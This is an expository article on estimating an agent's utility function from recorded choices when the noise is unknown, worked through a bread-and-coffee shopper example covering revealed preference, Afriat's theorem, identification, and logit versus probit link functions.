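# Inferring a rational agent's preferences from its choices when the noise is unknown: identification and robust estimation

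## The problem: a utility function, a record of choices and an unknown error

Preference inference is the task of working out what an agent wants from what it chooses. The usual model is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the agent prefers. A rational agent picks the available option with the highest number. If the record showed every choice exactly as the agent intended it, inference would be close to pure logic, because each choice would rule out every utility function that ranks another available option higher. But real records contain errors. People misreport what they bought, misread prices and press the wrong button, so some recorded choices are not the ones the utility function ranks highest. The observer usually does not know the size or pattern of these errors, and has to learn about both the errors and the preferences from the same data.

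Economists meet the problem when they use purchases to forecast demand or to test whether consumers maximise utility. Operations researchers call it inverse optimisation, which means estimating the objective of an optimisation problem from observed solutions. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) lists among its users transport planners who infer passengers' route preferences from traffic flows, and healthcare managers who study past treatment plans to design new ones that clinicians will accept. More recently, AI developers have met the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they ask people to compare a language model's outputs, fit a utility function to the answers, and train the model to produce outputs that score well on it. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices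 with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) notes that the statistical techniques are much the same as for other preference data.

### A shopper with two goods

An agent faces a series of choice problems, numbered i = 1, …, n. Problem i is the set Xᵢ of options open to the agent on one occasion. The agent's utility function is u(x; θ), where x is an option and the parameter θ consists of the unknown numbers that specify one utility function within a chosen family. Without error, the agent chooses the x in Xᵢ that maximizes u(x; θ). The observer knows the family and the options, sees a record of the choices, and wants to infer θ.

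Take a shopper who divides a budget between bread and coffee. Let b be the number of loaves, c the number of bags of coffee, and

u(b, c; θ) = θ log b + (1 − θ) log c,

with θ between 0 and 1. The logarithms make each further loaf worth a little less than the one before, and θ is the weight on bread. This family has a convenient property: a shopper who maximises u spends exactly the share θ of the budget on bread, whatever the prices. With θ = 0.6 and a budget of $50, that is $30 on bread, or ten loaves at $3 each.

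Data on the shopper can come in two forms. One is recorded quantities: what the shopper bought, at known prices and a known budget. A single exact record of this kind settles θ, because $30 out of $50 is 0.6. The other form is either-or choices. Suppose the observer offers basket A, with four loaves and one bag of coffee, against basket B, with two loaves and three bags. The difference in utility is θ log 2 − (1 − θ) log 3, which is positive when θ exceeds about 0.613. A shopper who takes B has therefore revealed only that θ is no higher than 0.613. It takes many pairs, with different tipping points, to close in on the number that one exact receipt would have given. (How far exact data can go without a convenient family is a separate matter; Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 settles when any well-behaved utility function at all can account for a finite list of purchases.)

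### Where the errors come from

Now let the record show $27.50 on bread where the shopper's utility function calls for $30. At least three different stories fit.

In the first, the shopper did spend $30 and the record is wrong. This is measurement noise, the difference between what the agent chose and what the record shows. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) gives examples from consumer data: households misreport their consumption in surveys, shop scanners make recording errors, and the recorded price is too high because the buyer used a coupon the observer never saw.

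Even when the record is correct, the shopper may have made a decision error, which is the difference between what the agent did and what its utility function ranks highest. Participants in an experiment may fumble with the interface (economists speak of a trembling hand) or misperceive a price because of how the screen presents it. Aguiar and Kashaev classify both as measurement error because they take the true value to be the purchase the participant intended. Strictly, both are decision errors, since the record accurately shows what the participant did. A large error in quantity can have little effect on utility. Spending $27.50 on bread instead of $30 lowers the shopper's utility by about 0.005, the same loss as having 25 cents less to spend, so the shopper has little reason to take care over it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues accordingly define a boundedly rational agent as one that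 accepts any option whose utility is within some margin δ of the best available.

The last story contains no error. The shopper had guests who drink coffee, so θ really was 0.55 that week and $27.50 was the best choice. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe Alice, who judges room temperatures by one utility function when she wants to relax and by another when she exercises. An observer who pools her answers will find that she prefers 16 degrees to 20 and also 20 to 16.

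All three explanations could lead to the same recorded number, and a longer record may not help, because each would produce bread shares scattered around 0.6. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues warn that an observer may mistake bounded rationality for measurement noise, or the reverse. Measurement noise occasionally puts the recorded basket outside the budget, where the shopper could not have chosen it, but noise that keeps the basket within the budget gives no such clue.

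The distinction still matters for what the observer should do next. If the noise is in the measurement, the observer should try to filter it out and predict the clean choice. If it is in the decision, the next purchase will also contain an error, and the forecast should allow for it. If tastes change from week to week, there is no single θ to recover, only a distribution of θ values. All of this assumes that the logarithmic family is correct. If it is not, no value of θ fits even a perfect record, and the remaining discrepancy also looks like noise. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of choice or noise and the real one.

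### Identification and consistency

The noise law G is the probability distribution of the noise, including how it depends on the choice problem. A parameter θ and a noise law G together determine a probability distribution of records, P(θ, G). With unlimited data, we could learn this distribution exactly, but nothing else.

Identification is the property that unlimited data would leave only one utility function. The usual statistical definition, which Basse and Bojinov (2020) take as the starting point of *A general theory of identification*, is that different parameters always produce different distributions of data. When the noise law is unknown too, the condition has to hold across all the noise laws that the analyst is prepared to consider:

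if P(θ, G) = P(θ′, G′), then θ = θ′.

Where it fails, two different parameters can lie behind the same data, and Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls them observationally equivalent. The identified set collects everything that unlimited data would leave possible. If the true distribution of records is P, it is

{θ′ : P(θ′, G′) = P for some admissible noise law G′}.

Identification means that this set has only one member. Lewbel's example also concerns a household budget. An observer who knows only that the average household spends a share β of its budget on food can conclude only that the share it spends on clothing lies between 0 and 1 − β, and more data on food would not narrow this range.

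Exact choices cannot be used to distinguish u from 2u, or from any other increasing transformation of u, because they all rank the options the same way. This ambiguity does not count as a failure of identification. Analysts fix the units by convention and ask for θ only up to such rescaling. In the logarithmic family, the units are already fixed because the two weights add up to one.

An estimator is a rule that turns n records into a guess θ̂ₙ of the true value θ. It is consistent if, for every margin ε > 0, the probability that θ̂ₙ misses θ by more than ε goes to zero as n increases.

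The shopper example shows the difference between the two ideas. Suppose each recorded bread share equals θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we estimate θ by averaging the records. Suppose first that the noise averages zero. The estimate then differs from θ only by sampling error, which shrinks toward zero as independent records are added. The standard error is 0.01 with 100 records and 0.001 with 10,000.

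Suppose instead that the shopper systematically forgets some purchases when filling in the survey, so the noise has a nonzero average. The analyst knows only that this average lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The average of the records converges to 0.6. A shopper with θ = 0.6 and no bias would produce this result, but so would a shopper with θ = 0.5 who over-reports bread by 0.1. The identified set is therefore the interval from 0.5 to 0.7. Ten thousand records locate its centre very precisely, but its width would remain 0.2 even with a million.

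Lewbel points out that a parameter cannot be estimated consistently unless it is identified. Identification alone does not make an estimator consistent, however. In the unbiased case θ is identified, but an estimator that uses only the first record does not improve as more records are added. A good method therefore has to restrict the noise distribution enough to identify θ and use an estimator that exploits that restriction.

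An identified set can still be narrow enough to answer a particular question. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) defines a feature of the parameters as identified if it is the same for all observationally equivalent parameters. Four loaves and two bags of coffee rank above two loaves and three bags for every θ between 0.5 and 0.7, so the data identify that ranking. They do not identify the ranking of A and B, because it reverses at θ = 0.613, which lies inside the interval.

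### Random utility and the link function

In either-or data, noise appears as inconsistency. If the shopper is offered A and B on ten occasions, she may choose A on seven of them. It is therefore natural to model the choice as a probability, and *Recovering utility* (2023) takes as its basic object a function q(x, y), the probability that an agent with given preferences chooses x over y.

The most common way to connect this chance to utility is the random utility model, in which the agent maximises utility plus a random term that the observer does not see. The agent picks x over y when u(x; θ) + εₓ exceeds u(y; θ) + εᵧ. Rearranging,

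Pr(x over y) = Pr(εᵧ − εₓ < u(x; θ) − u(y; θ)) = F(u(x; θ) − u(y; θ)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two random terms. F is the link function: it turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice. If the noise favours neither option, F(0) = ½, so an indifferent agent chooses each option half the time, and larger differences push the probability towards 0 or 1.

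Two link functions dominate practice. If the random terms follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit link,

Pr(x over y) = Φ((u(x; θ) − u(y; θ))/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ the standard deviation of the noise difference. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve from the statistics of extreme values, the result is the logit link,

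Pr(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x; θ) − u(y; θ))/s)),

with s again a measure of spread. For a shopper with θ = 0.7 the utility difference between A and B is 0.156. With a probit link and σ = 0.1 the shopper takes A about 94 per cent of the time; with σ = 0.2, about 78 per cent.

The fields that built the model interpreted its random term differently. The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce treated choice itself as a matter of chance. The economist Daniel McFadden adapted their work to build practical empirical models, as he recalled in Access Magazine, but he treated each person's choice as deterministic. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the randomness in his approach lies in what the analyst does not know about the people and the options. On that interpretation, the shopper who takes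 B three times in ten makes no mistakes. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so analysts can estimate the model without choosing between them, but the formula alone cannot show whether the shopper erred.

### What can be unknown about the noise

"Unknown noise" covers situations of very different difficulty.

The mildest case is unknown spread, where the analyst trusts the probit form, say, but not any particular σ. One pair of baskets is then not enough to identify θ. A shopper who takes A over B 94 per cent of the time may have θ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, or θ = 0.787 and σ = 0.2. A second pair can separate these possibilities. Offered four loaves with two bags or two loaves with three bags, the shopper would choose the second basket about once in 7,000 occasions if σ = 0.1 and about once in 90 if σ = 0.2. In utility families that do not fix their own units, doubling both utility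 and spread leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine the scale of either. This does not affect the ranking of baskets, but it is a problem if utility is supposed to be in dollars, as in studies of willingness to pay, although Lewbel points out that the price itself supplies the right scale there.

The shape of the noise distribution may also be unknown. Logit and probit links with the same standard deviation are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ considerably in the tails. At a utility difference of six times s, the agent chooses the worse option about once in 400 occasions under the logit model and about once in 2,100 under the probit model. An analyst who infers utilities from rare mistakes will therefore get different answers from the two models. The analyst also can't observe the noise directly to learn its shape. *Time will tell* (2018) calls its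 distribution "intrinsically unobservable" and instead uses the time the agent takes to decide, which an observer can record.

Both of these cases rely on the strong assumption that a single F applies to every pair of options. If the error instead depends on the choice problem in an unknown way, each pair has its own link function. For example, the shopper may compare two small baskets carefully but guess between two large ones, or may reach for whatever is on the left when in a hurry. If basket A is always on the left, the shopper may choose it often because they like bread or because they tend to reach left. Repeating the same offer, however many times, measures only the combined effect.

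## What exact choices would reveal

Suppose the shopper bought exactly what the utility function ranks highest, and the receipts record it without error. In the logarithmic family, one receipt then determines θ. This result depends on the family, which real purchases may not fit. Take two receipts for $6 each. With bread at $1 and coffee at $2, the shopper bought four loaves and one bag. With bread at $2 and coffee at $1, the shopper bought one loaf and four bags. Bread's share of spending is two thirds on the first receipt and one third on the second, so no single value of θ explains both. The observer can still ask whether any other utility function would explain them.

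### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function rationalises every possible record of choices, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. A test of rationality therefore needs some restriction on the utility function. The usual one is local non-satiation, which means that every basket has a better one very close to it. A shopper who always likes more of both goods satisfies this.

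We can then infer preferences from purchases. Write xᵢ for the basket bought on occasion i, pᵢ for the prices, and pᵢ·y for what basket y would have cost at those prices. If pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·y, the shopper could have afforded y, so xᵢ is at least as good as y. If the inequality is strict, xᵢ is strictly better, because the shopper could have bought something better than y for the same money.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles in these rankings. There must be no chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed at least as good as the next and the last is revealed strictly better than the first. It is easy to see that a utility maximiser obeys the axiom. Along such a chain we would have u(x₁) ≥ u(x₂) ≥ … ≥ u(xₖ) > u(x₁), which is impossible. (The argument about change needs something to spend the change on. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a maximiser can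 violate GARP when all goods come in whole units, but not if at least one good is divisible, even one that the observer does not see.)

Afriat's theorem supplies the converse. For any finite list of n purchases, four statements are equivalent:

- Some locally non-satiated preference rationalises the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u₁, …, uₙ and positive numbers λ₁, …, λₙ such that, for every i and j, uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).
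- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) gives Hal Varian's interpretation, in which uᵢ measures the utility of purchase i and λᵢ measures the marginal utility of income on that occasion. The utility of basket j can then exceed that of basket i by at most λᵢ times the extra dollars j would have cost at i's prices. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can solve them. Checking GARP directly is also fast, taking on the order of n³ steps according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025).

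Surprisingly, if any non-satiated preference explains a finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets, so does a concave utility function, in which each further unit is worth no more than the one before. Such purchases therefore can't show that a shopper's utility is not concave. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) recounts Philip Reny's 2015 result that, for infinite datasets, GARP still determines whether a rationalising utility function exists, but that function need not have all the properties of Afriat's.

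### A utility function from two receipts

For the shopper's two receipts, p₁ = (1, 2) and x₁ = (4, 1), while p₂ = (2, 1) and x₂ = (1, 4). At the first prices the second basket would have cost 1 + 8 = $9, and at the second prices the first basket would have cost 8 + 1 = $9. Neither was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so there is no cycle and GARP holds. The Afriat inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂.

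One solution is u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Afriat's construction turns any solution into a utility function by taking the lowest of n planes, one for each purchase:

u(x) = minᵢ {uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ)}.

Here that gives

u(b, c) = min{b + 2c − 6, 2b + c − 6}.

Any basket the shopper could buy for $6 at the first prices has b + 2c ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 0. The chosen basket, (4, 1), has utility 0, so no affordable basket was better. The same argument works for (1, 4) at the second prices. The two receipts are therefore consistent with utility maximisation, although no utility function in the logarithmic family fits them.

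If the baskets are swapped, the shopper spends $9 on (1, 4) at the first prices and $9 on (4, 1) at the second. Each time, the other basket would have cost $6. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

Solutions are rarely unique, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) stresses that many utility functions may fit the same finite dataset. For the original receipts, u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2 also satisfy the inequalities and yield min{b + 2c − 6, 2b + c − 4}. This function ranks (1, 4) above (4, 1), whereas the earlier one ranks them equally. A third solution, with u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, ranks (4, 1) above (1, 4). The observer can trust only the rankings that the purchases reveal, either directly or through a chain. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) shows that, among purchased baskets, these are exactly the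 rankings on which all the rationalising utility functions agree.

Passing the test can also be weak evidence that the shopper maximises anything. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, calculate what share of all possible ways to spend a set of budgets would satisfy GARP. In their illustration with two budgets, the share is 40/49, or about 82 per cent, with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. If the number of purchases stays fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A cycle requires at least one basket that spends heavily on goods that were comparatively cheap on another occasion, and with many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money too thinly for that. A supermarket dataset with hundreds of products and a few shopping trips per household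 will therefore pass almost regardless of how people choose.

### What no choice can reveal

More receipts would narrow the set of possible rankings, but even unlimited exact choices among baskets would determine utility only up to an increasing transformation. They can show that the shopper prefers A to B and C to D, but not which preference is stronger.

Choices among lotteries reveal more, provided the agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, with utilities 0, 0.7 and 1. The agent prefers $50 for certain to a 60 per cent chance of $100, since 0.7 exceeds 0.6. Squaring the utilities keeps the order of the prizes but reverses this choice, because the utility of $50 falls to 0.49. Only transformations of the form αu + β, with α positive, preserve all choices among lotteries, and they change only the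 scale and origin of the utilities. An analyst can therefore assign 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best, and infer the other utilities from the agent's choices. The utility of $50 is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between $50 for certain and a gamble that yields $100 with that probability and otherwise nothing.

### Why uniqueness is not enough

A uniqueness result of this kind assumes that the observer knows the whole preference relation. An experiment yields only a finite number of choices, and a preference that fits them all may be badly wrong about others. *Recovering utility* therefore disputes the view, common among decision theorists, that such a result proves an observer can recover utility from choices.

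*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) studies an experimenter who offers an agent one pair of options after another. The tested options eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the space of options, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of them. The agent answers without error according to a continuous preference, one in which small changes to the options do not abruptly reverse a strict ranking. After each answer, the experimenter picks some continuous preference that fits all the answers so far. The paper proves that these estimates need not approach the truth. Whatever the agent's preference, some sequence of such estimates converges to indifference between all options.

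The published version of the paper, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2021), gives a simple example of how an estimate can go wrong. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent, Bob, prefers larger numbers. The estimated utility function uₖ equals 1 at option 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at option 1/k, and then rises back to 1 at option 1. Suppose a finite experiment never offers option 0. If 1/k is below the smallest option tested, uₖ rises over the whole tested range and fits every answer. But it ranks option 0, Bob's worst, equal to option 1, his best. Asking more questions does not fix this, because the experimenter can always choose a larger k and move the dip closer to 0. As k grows, the estimates approach a preference in which option 0 ties with every other option.

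Applying the same trick everywhere at once makes the estimated preferences converge to total indifference. Suppose the utility function swings up to its maximum and down to its minimum between each pair of neighbouring tested options, but keeps the correct order at the tested options themselves, so it still fits all the answers. As the tested options get closer together, every option has ever closer neighbours with very high utility and others with very low utility. Under the usual definition of convergence for preferences, the limit ranks x at least as high as y if the estimates do so for options arbitrarily close to x and y. That condition now holds for every pair in both directions, so the limit is indifferent between all options.

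An experimenter who had infinitely many answers, covering a dense set of options, could deduce the agent's preference exactly, because two continuous preferences that agree on a dense set agree everywhere. With finitely many answers, continuity doesn't determine the preference, since some continuous function passes through any finite set of points. In the terms of the previous section, the preference is identified, but an estimator that picks any continuous preference that fits the data is not consistent.

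Utility functions can converge to the wrong limit even when the preferences they represent are correct. *Recovering utility* gives an example in which the analyst knows the agent's preference over lotteries perfectly at every stage and only has to choose a utility function to represent it. To fix the units, the analyst requires that the squares of the prizes' utilities add up to 1. Take the utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 from above, divide them by k, and add whatever constant satisfies the requirement. For k = 100 the result is roughly 0.572, 0.579 and 0.582. These utilities represent the same preference as before, because the middle one is still 70 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest. But as k grows, all three converge to 0.577, and the limiting utility function represents an agent who doesn't care which prize arrives. This happens because the requirement fixes the scale but not the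 origin, so the added constant can make up almost all of each utility as the differences between them shrink.

### A known direction of improvement

Both failures disappear if the analyst knows in advance that certain changes, such as adding money, make an option better. Suppose the shopper picks a basket of 3.9 loaves and 1.9 bags over one of 2.1 loaves and 3.1 bags. If more of each good is never worse, the shopper must also prefer every basket with at least 3.9 loaves and 1.9 bags to every basket with at most 2.1 loaves and 3.1 bags. For example, the shopper must prefer (4, 2) to (2, 3), a pair the experimenter never offered. The assumption also rules out any utility function that swings up and down between tested options, because it would sometimes fall as the basket grew.

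This is the idea behind Theorem 5 of *Recovering utility*. The options there are acts, each of which pays a money lottery that depends on the state of the world, such as whether it rains. One act dominates another if, in every state, its lottery gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any given sum. The theorem shows that some sequence of finite experiments recovers, in the limit, any preference that is continuous and never ranks a dominated act above the act that dominates it. Any estimates that share these two properties and fit the agent's answers, including any reported ties, converge to the agent's preference.

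Theorem 2 extends the result from preferences to utilities. It covers preferences that follow expected utility when the payout does not depend on the state, and it sets the utility of the lowest sum to 0 and that of the highest to 1. If the estimated preferences converge to the true preferences, the estimated utilities converge to the true utilities. The proof uses the fact that a sum's utility is the chance of the top prize that the agent values equally. If the estimates for $50 converged to 0.8 while the true utility was 0.7, an agent with the limiting preferences would be indifferent between $50 and an 80 per cent chance of $100, and also between $50 and a 70 per cent chance of $100. The agent would then be indifferent between the two chances, which the utility scale rules out. For many models, the theorem also separately recovers the agent's rule for combining utilities across states,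 so an analyst can distinguish caution about risk from pessimism about which state will occur.

For baskets of goods, *Preference Identification* shows that as answers accumulate, either no continuous preference in which more of all goods is strictly better fits them, or the set of such preferences that fit shrinks towards a single one. This result doesn't assume that the agent has a true preference. Purchases from budgets need an extra condition. Chambers and colleagues cite a 1978 theorem by Andreu Mas-Colell that recovers the preference from an ever-richer list of purchases, provided that demand does not respond too sharply to income. Without a condition of this kind, two different preferences can lead to the same purchases, as an example by Lloyd Shapley shows.

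In some choice problems, people don't all have to prefer the same direction. Families choosing among lotteries over school places, for example, need not rank the schools the same way. The 2021 paper gives a broader requirement that can replace monotonicity. The analyst must draw the estimates from a class of preferences that have no thick bands of indifference, and the class must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Bob's example breaks the second condition, since the estimates have no thick indifference but their limit does. Expected-utility preferences over a fixed list of prizes meet both conditions once the analyst excludes total indifference, so they would work in the school case. Chambers and colleagues also stress that a large class does no harm as long as it meets the conditions. An analyst who suspects that Bob discounts the future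 at a constant rate can estimate his preferences without assuming it, then check whether the estimates converge to a preference of that form.

Neither kind of restriction removes the need to test options throughout the relevant space. If the experimenter leaves a whole region of baskets untested, preferences within it can remain unknown, unless the assumed family ties them to preferences elsewhere. (*Recovering utility* also has a theorem for agents who make mistakes, which belongs with the estimators for either-or choices.)

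### How quickly exact choices determine a parametric objective

The convergence theorems for exact choices leave open how much data is enough, but there is now a sharp answer for utility functions with a fixed number of parameters. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) consider utilities of the form u(x; θ) = θ·ψ(x), where ψ(x) is a list of known features of the option and θ contains d unknown weights. The logarithmic family has this form, with log b and log c as the features. The observer sees T exact choices from problems drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each choice rules out some values of θ, and the observer picks one of the remaining values by minimising a convex criterion with a unique solution.

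The question is how often the estimate will fail on a new problem, in the sense that the agent's choice is not among the options that the estimated utility ranks highest. For T > 2(d + log(1/β)), the failure rate is at most

(2/T)(d + log(1/β))

with probability at least 1 − β. With ten parameters, 1,000 choices and β = 0.05, that comes to 2.6 per cent. Ten times as many choices reduce the bound to 0.26 per cent. By comparison, ten times as many noisy records of the shopper's bread share reduce the standard error only by a factor of about 3.2.

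The shopper example shows where the 1/T comes from. Each either-or offer has a tipping point, and the shopper takes the basket with more bread if θ lies above it. Suppose the observer reports the smallest θ consistent with the answers. This estimate equals the highest tipping point among the offers where the shopper took more bread, so a single offer determines it. The estimate can mispredict the shopper's choice on a new offer only if that offer's tipping point lies between the estimate and the true θ, in which case the new offer would have determined the estimate had it been in the data. All T + 1 offers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the one that would determine the estimate from all of them, and the chance that the new offer does so is at most 1/(T + 1). With d parameters, at most d observations determine the estimate, and the same reasoning gives an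 average failure rate of at most d/(T + 1).

The guarantee has a gap, because an estimate can avoid failure by being indifferent. Fatemi and colleagues give an example in which an agent picks two numbers between −1 and 1. The agent always sets the first number to 1, and sets the second to −1 or 1 depending on the circumstances. A utility function that counts only the first number fits every possible record, since the agent's choice always ties for best, but it gives no hint about the second number. This resembles the drift towards total indifference, now inside a family with three parameters. Their remedy is to demand a margin. The estimated utility must rank the agent's choice above each rejected option x by at least the distance between the two options' features:

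θ·(ψ(chosen) − ψ(x)) ≥ ‖ψ(chosen) − ψ(x)‖.

With this requirement, the estimated utility has a single best option, which matches the agent's choice on new problems at the same d/T rate. This works only if there is some room inside the set of consistent parameters. There always is when each problem offers finitely many options and the agent's best option is unique.

No method can improve on the rate in general. For every learning method there is some θ and some distribution of choice problems for which the method needs on the order of (d + log(1/β))/ε observations to bring its error below ε with probability 1 − β. The hard case may differ from method to method, so Fatemi and colleagues also construct a single case that is hard for every estimator that minimises or maximises a linear function of θ. Each observation confines θ to a strip between two parallel planes at a random angle. The strips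 intersect in a many-sided region around the true θ, and the estimate is one of the region's corners, where planes from exactly d different observations meet. The average failure rate is exactly d/(T + 1). This result cannot extend to all estimators, because one whose criterion happened to select the true θ would make no errors even without data.

In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 parameters, the error fell in proportion to 1/T and was larger with more parameters, as the theory predicts. The estimator with the margin did best in all three cases. If the features are bounded and an observer predicts each choice before seeing it, the accumulated loss of utility grows only like d log T.

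These bounds apply to predictions on problems like those in the data, not to the distance between the estimate and θ. If the offers rarely have tipping points near 0.6, the observer may predict almost every choice correctly and still know θ only roughly. The bounds also require choices without errors, and Fatemi and colleagues leave noisy data to future work. Suppose a shopper with θ = 0.6 mistakenly takes the basket with more bread on an offer with a tipping point of 0.7. The smallest consistent θ rises to 0.7. If the shopper then correctly declines the extra bread on an offer with a tipping point of 0.65, no value of θ is consistent with both choices.

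## How unknown noise destroys identification

Once the shopper can make mistakes, no single choice rules out any value of θ. The observer has to use choice frequencies instead, such as how often the shopper picks A over B. Every frequency depends on both the preferences and the noise, so a wrong belief about the noise leads to a wrong belief about the preferences. How much the observer can still learn about the preferences depends on which feature of the noise is unknown.

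### Location: a lean that looks like a taste

In the survey example, a shopper with θ = 0.5 who over-reported bread by 0.1 produced the same average as an accurate shopper with θ = 0.6. Choices between two baskets have the same problem. Suppose a shop displays its bread so attractively that the shopper, on average, overrates each basket by 0.1(log b − log c). The basket's utility would rise by the same amount if θ were 0.1 higher. A shopper with θ = 0.6 who responds to the display therefore chooses just like a shopper with θ = 0.7 who ignores it, whatever pairs the observer offers. Between baskets A and B, the display shifts the perceived difference in utility by 0.18 in favour of A, which, with a probit link and σ = 0.1, raises the chance of choosing A from 41 to 94 per cent.

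Some biases are easier to detect than others. The observer can detect the habit of reaching left by swapping the baskets, but swapping doesn't reveal the display's effect, because that bias moves with the bread.

Limited attention can also tilt choices towards one option. Suppose the shopper notices only A on 20 per cent of occasions, only B on 10 per cent, and both on the rest. An indifferent shopper then takes A 20 + 70/2 = 55 per cent of the time, so one who takes it 53 per cent of the time prefers B. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, shows that with two options, this kind of inattention still leaves a single dividing line between preferring A and preferring B, but can move it away from 50 per cent. Without knowing the attention rates, an observer does not know where that line is.

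A third option makes identification harder. Suppose the shopper notices A and C half the time, notices A and B the other half, and is indifferent between A and B. If C is a poor basket, the shopper takes A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. If C is excellent, A and B get 25 per cent each. So comparing A's share with B's is not enough to rank them. Komarova finds that certain balances among the attention probabilities restore a simple rule, but these conditions become more restrictive as the number of options grows. Without them, opposite rankings can produce the same shares.

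### Scale: a strong preference or a steady hand

Under the logit link, a shopper whose utility gap between two baskets is 1 and whose noise has spread s = 1 takes the better basket 73 per cent of the time. So does a shopper with a gap of 2 and a spread of 2. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (2013) gives a one-line proof that, for any noise distribution, multiplying the gap and the noise by the same positive constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The choice depends only on the sign of the gap plus the noise, and the multiplication preserves that sign. For agents who plan ahead, Rawat and Rust (2026) derive the corresponding logit formula in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the probabilities depend on the value of each action divided by the noise scale.

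Choices also don't identify the zero point of utility, since adding a constant to every utility leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can give identical answers about a set of drinks even though one likes them all and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, an analyst cannot link the results of two studies unless the studies share at least one drink.

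With a constant noise spread, a single agent's choices still reveal the ratio of any two gaps, but comparisons between agents become unreliable. If one shopper takes A over B 73 per cent of the time and another does 88 per cent of the time, the second may care twice as much about the difference or may be half as noisy. An analyst who wants to give A to whoever values it more cannot tell from these choices which shopper that is.

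If the spread differs between choice problems, the analyst can get even one agent's ranking wrong. Suppose the shopper takes A over C 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. With a common spread of 1, A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 2, so B is better than A. But if A and C are hard to compare, and the spread is 3 for that pair and still 1 for B and C, then A is better than C by 3 and so better than B. The logarithmic family, which fixes its own units, has the same problem. Two pairs of baskets were enough to determine θ and σ there because both pairs had the same σ. If each pair has its own σ, the analyst can infer only that θ is above 0.613 from a shopper who takes A over B 94 per cent of the time, and the second pair does not narrow that range.

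This difficulty arises in real data. *Time will tell* reports that Buschena and Zilberman (2000) compared theories of choice under risk on a single dataset. Theories that depart from expected utility did better when they assumed a constant noise spread, but no theory improved on expected utility when they let the spread vary.

### Shape: how much stronger is 95 per cent than 60?

Suppose the shopper chooses one basket over another 60 per cent of the time in one pair and 95 per cent in a second. To find the gaps in utility, the analyst must invert the link function. Under the logit link, the gaps are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.944. Under the probit link, they are 0.253 and 1.645. If the first gap is worth $1 and utility rises in proportion to money, the second is worth $7.26 under logit and $6.49 under probit.

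The observer could in principle learn the shape of the noise from the choices, because the logit and probit links make different predictions about chains of comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that odds multiply along a chain under the logit model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model when it describes pairs. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the odds of A beating C are (7/3)² = 49/9, a probability of 84.5 per cent. Under the probit link, the utility gap between A and C is 2 × 0.524, which gives a probability of 85.3 per cent.

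Telling these predictions apart takes a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the wrong link in a test at the 5 per cent level, the observer needs about 15,500 comparisons of A with C, even if the two 70 per cent rates are known exactly. If the observer has to estimate those rates as well, they need about 35,000 comparisons of each pair.

Cattelan's main example shows how little a typical dataset can help us choose between the logit and probit links. In it, 303 students in Vienna compared universities for a semester abroad, two at a time. If we split the undecided answers equally, London beat Paris 65.7 per cent of the time and Paris beat Milan 64.6 per cent. From these rates, the logit link predicts 77.8 per cent for London against Milan, and the probit link predicts 78.2 per cent. The actual figure was 77.2 per cent, and its standard error of about 2.4 points is much larger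 than the gap between the two predictions. Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted logit and probit models are usually very similar in practice.

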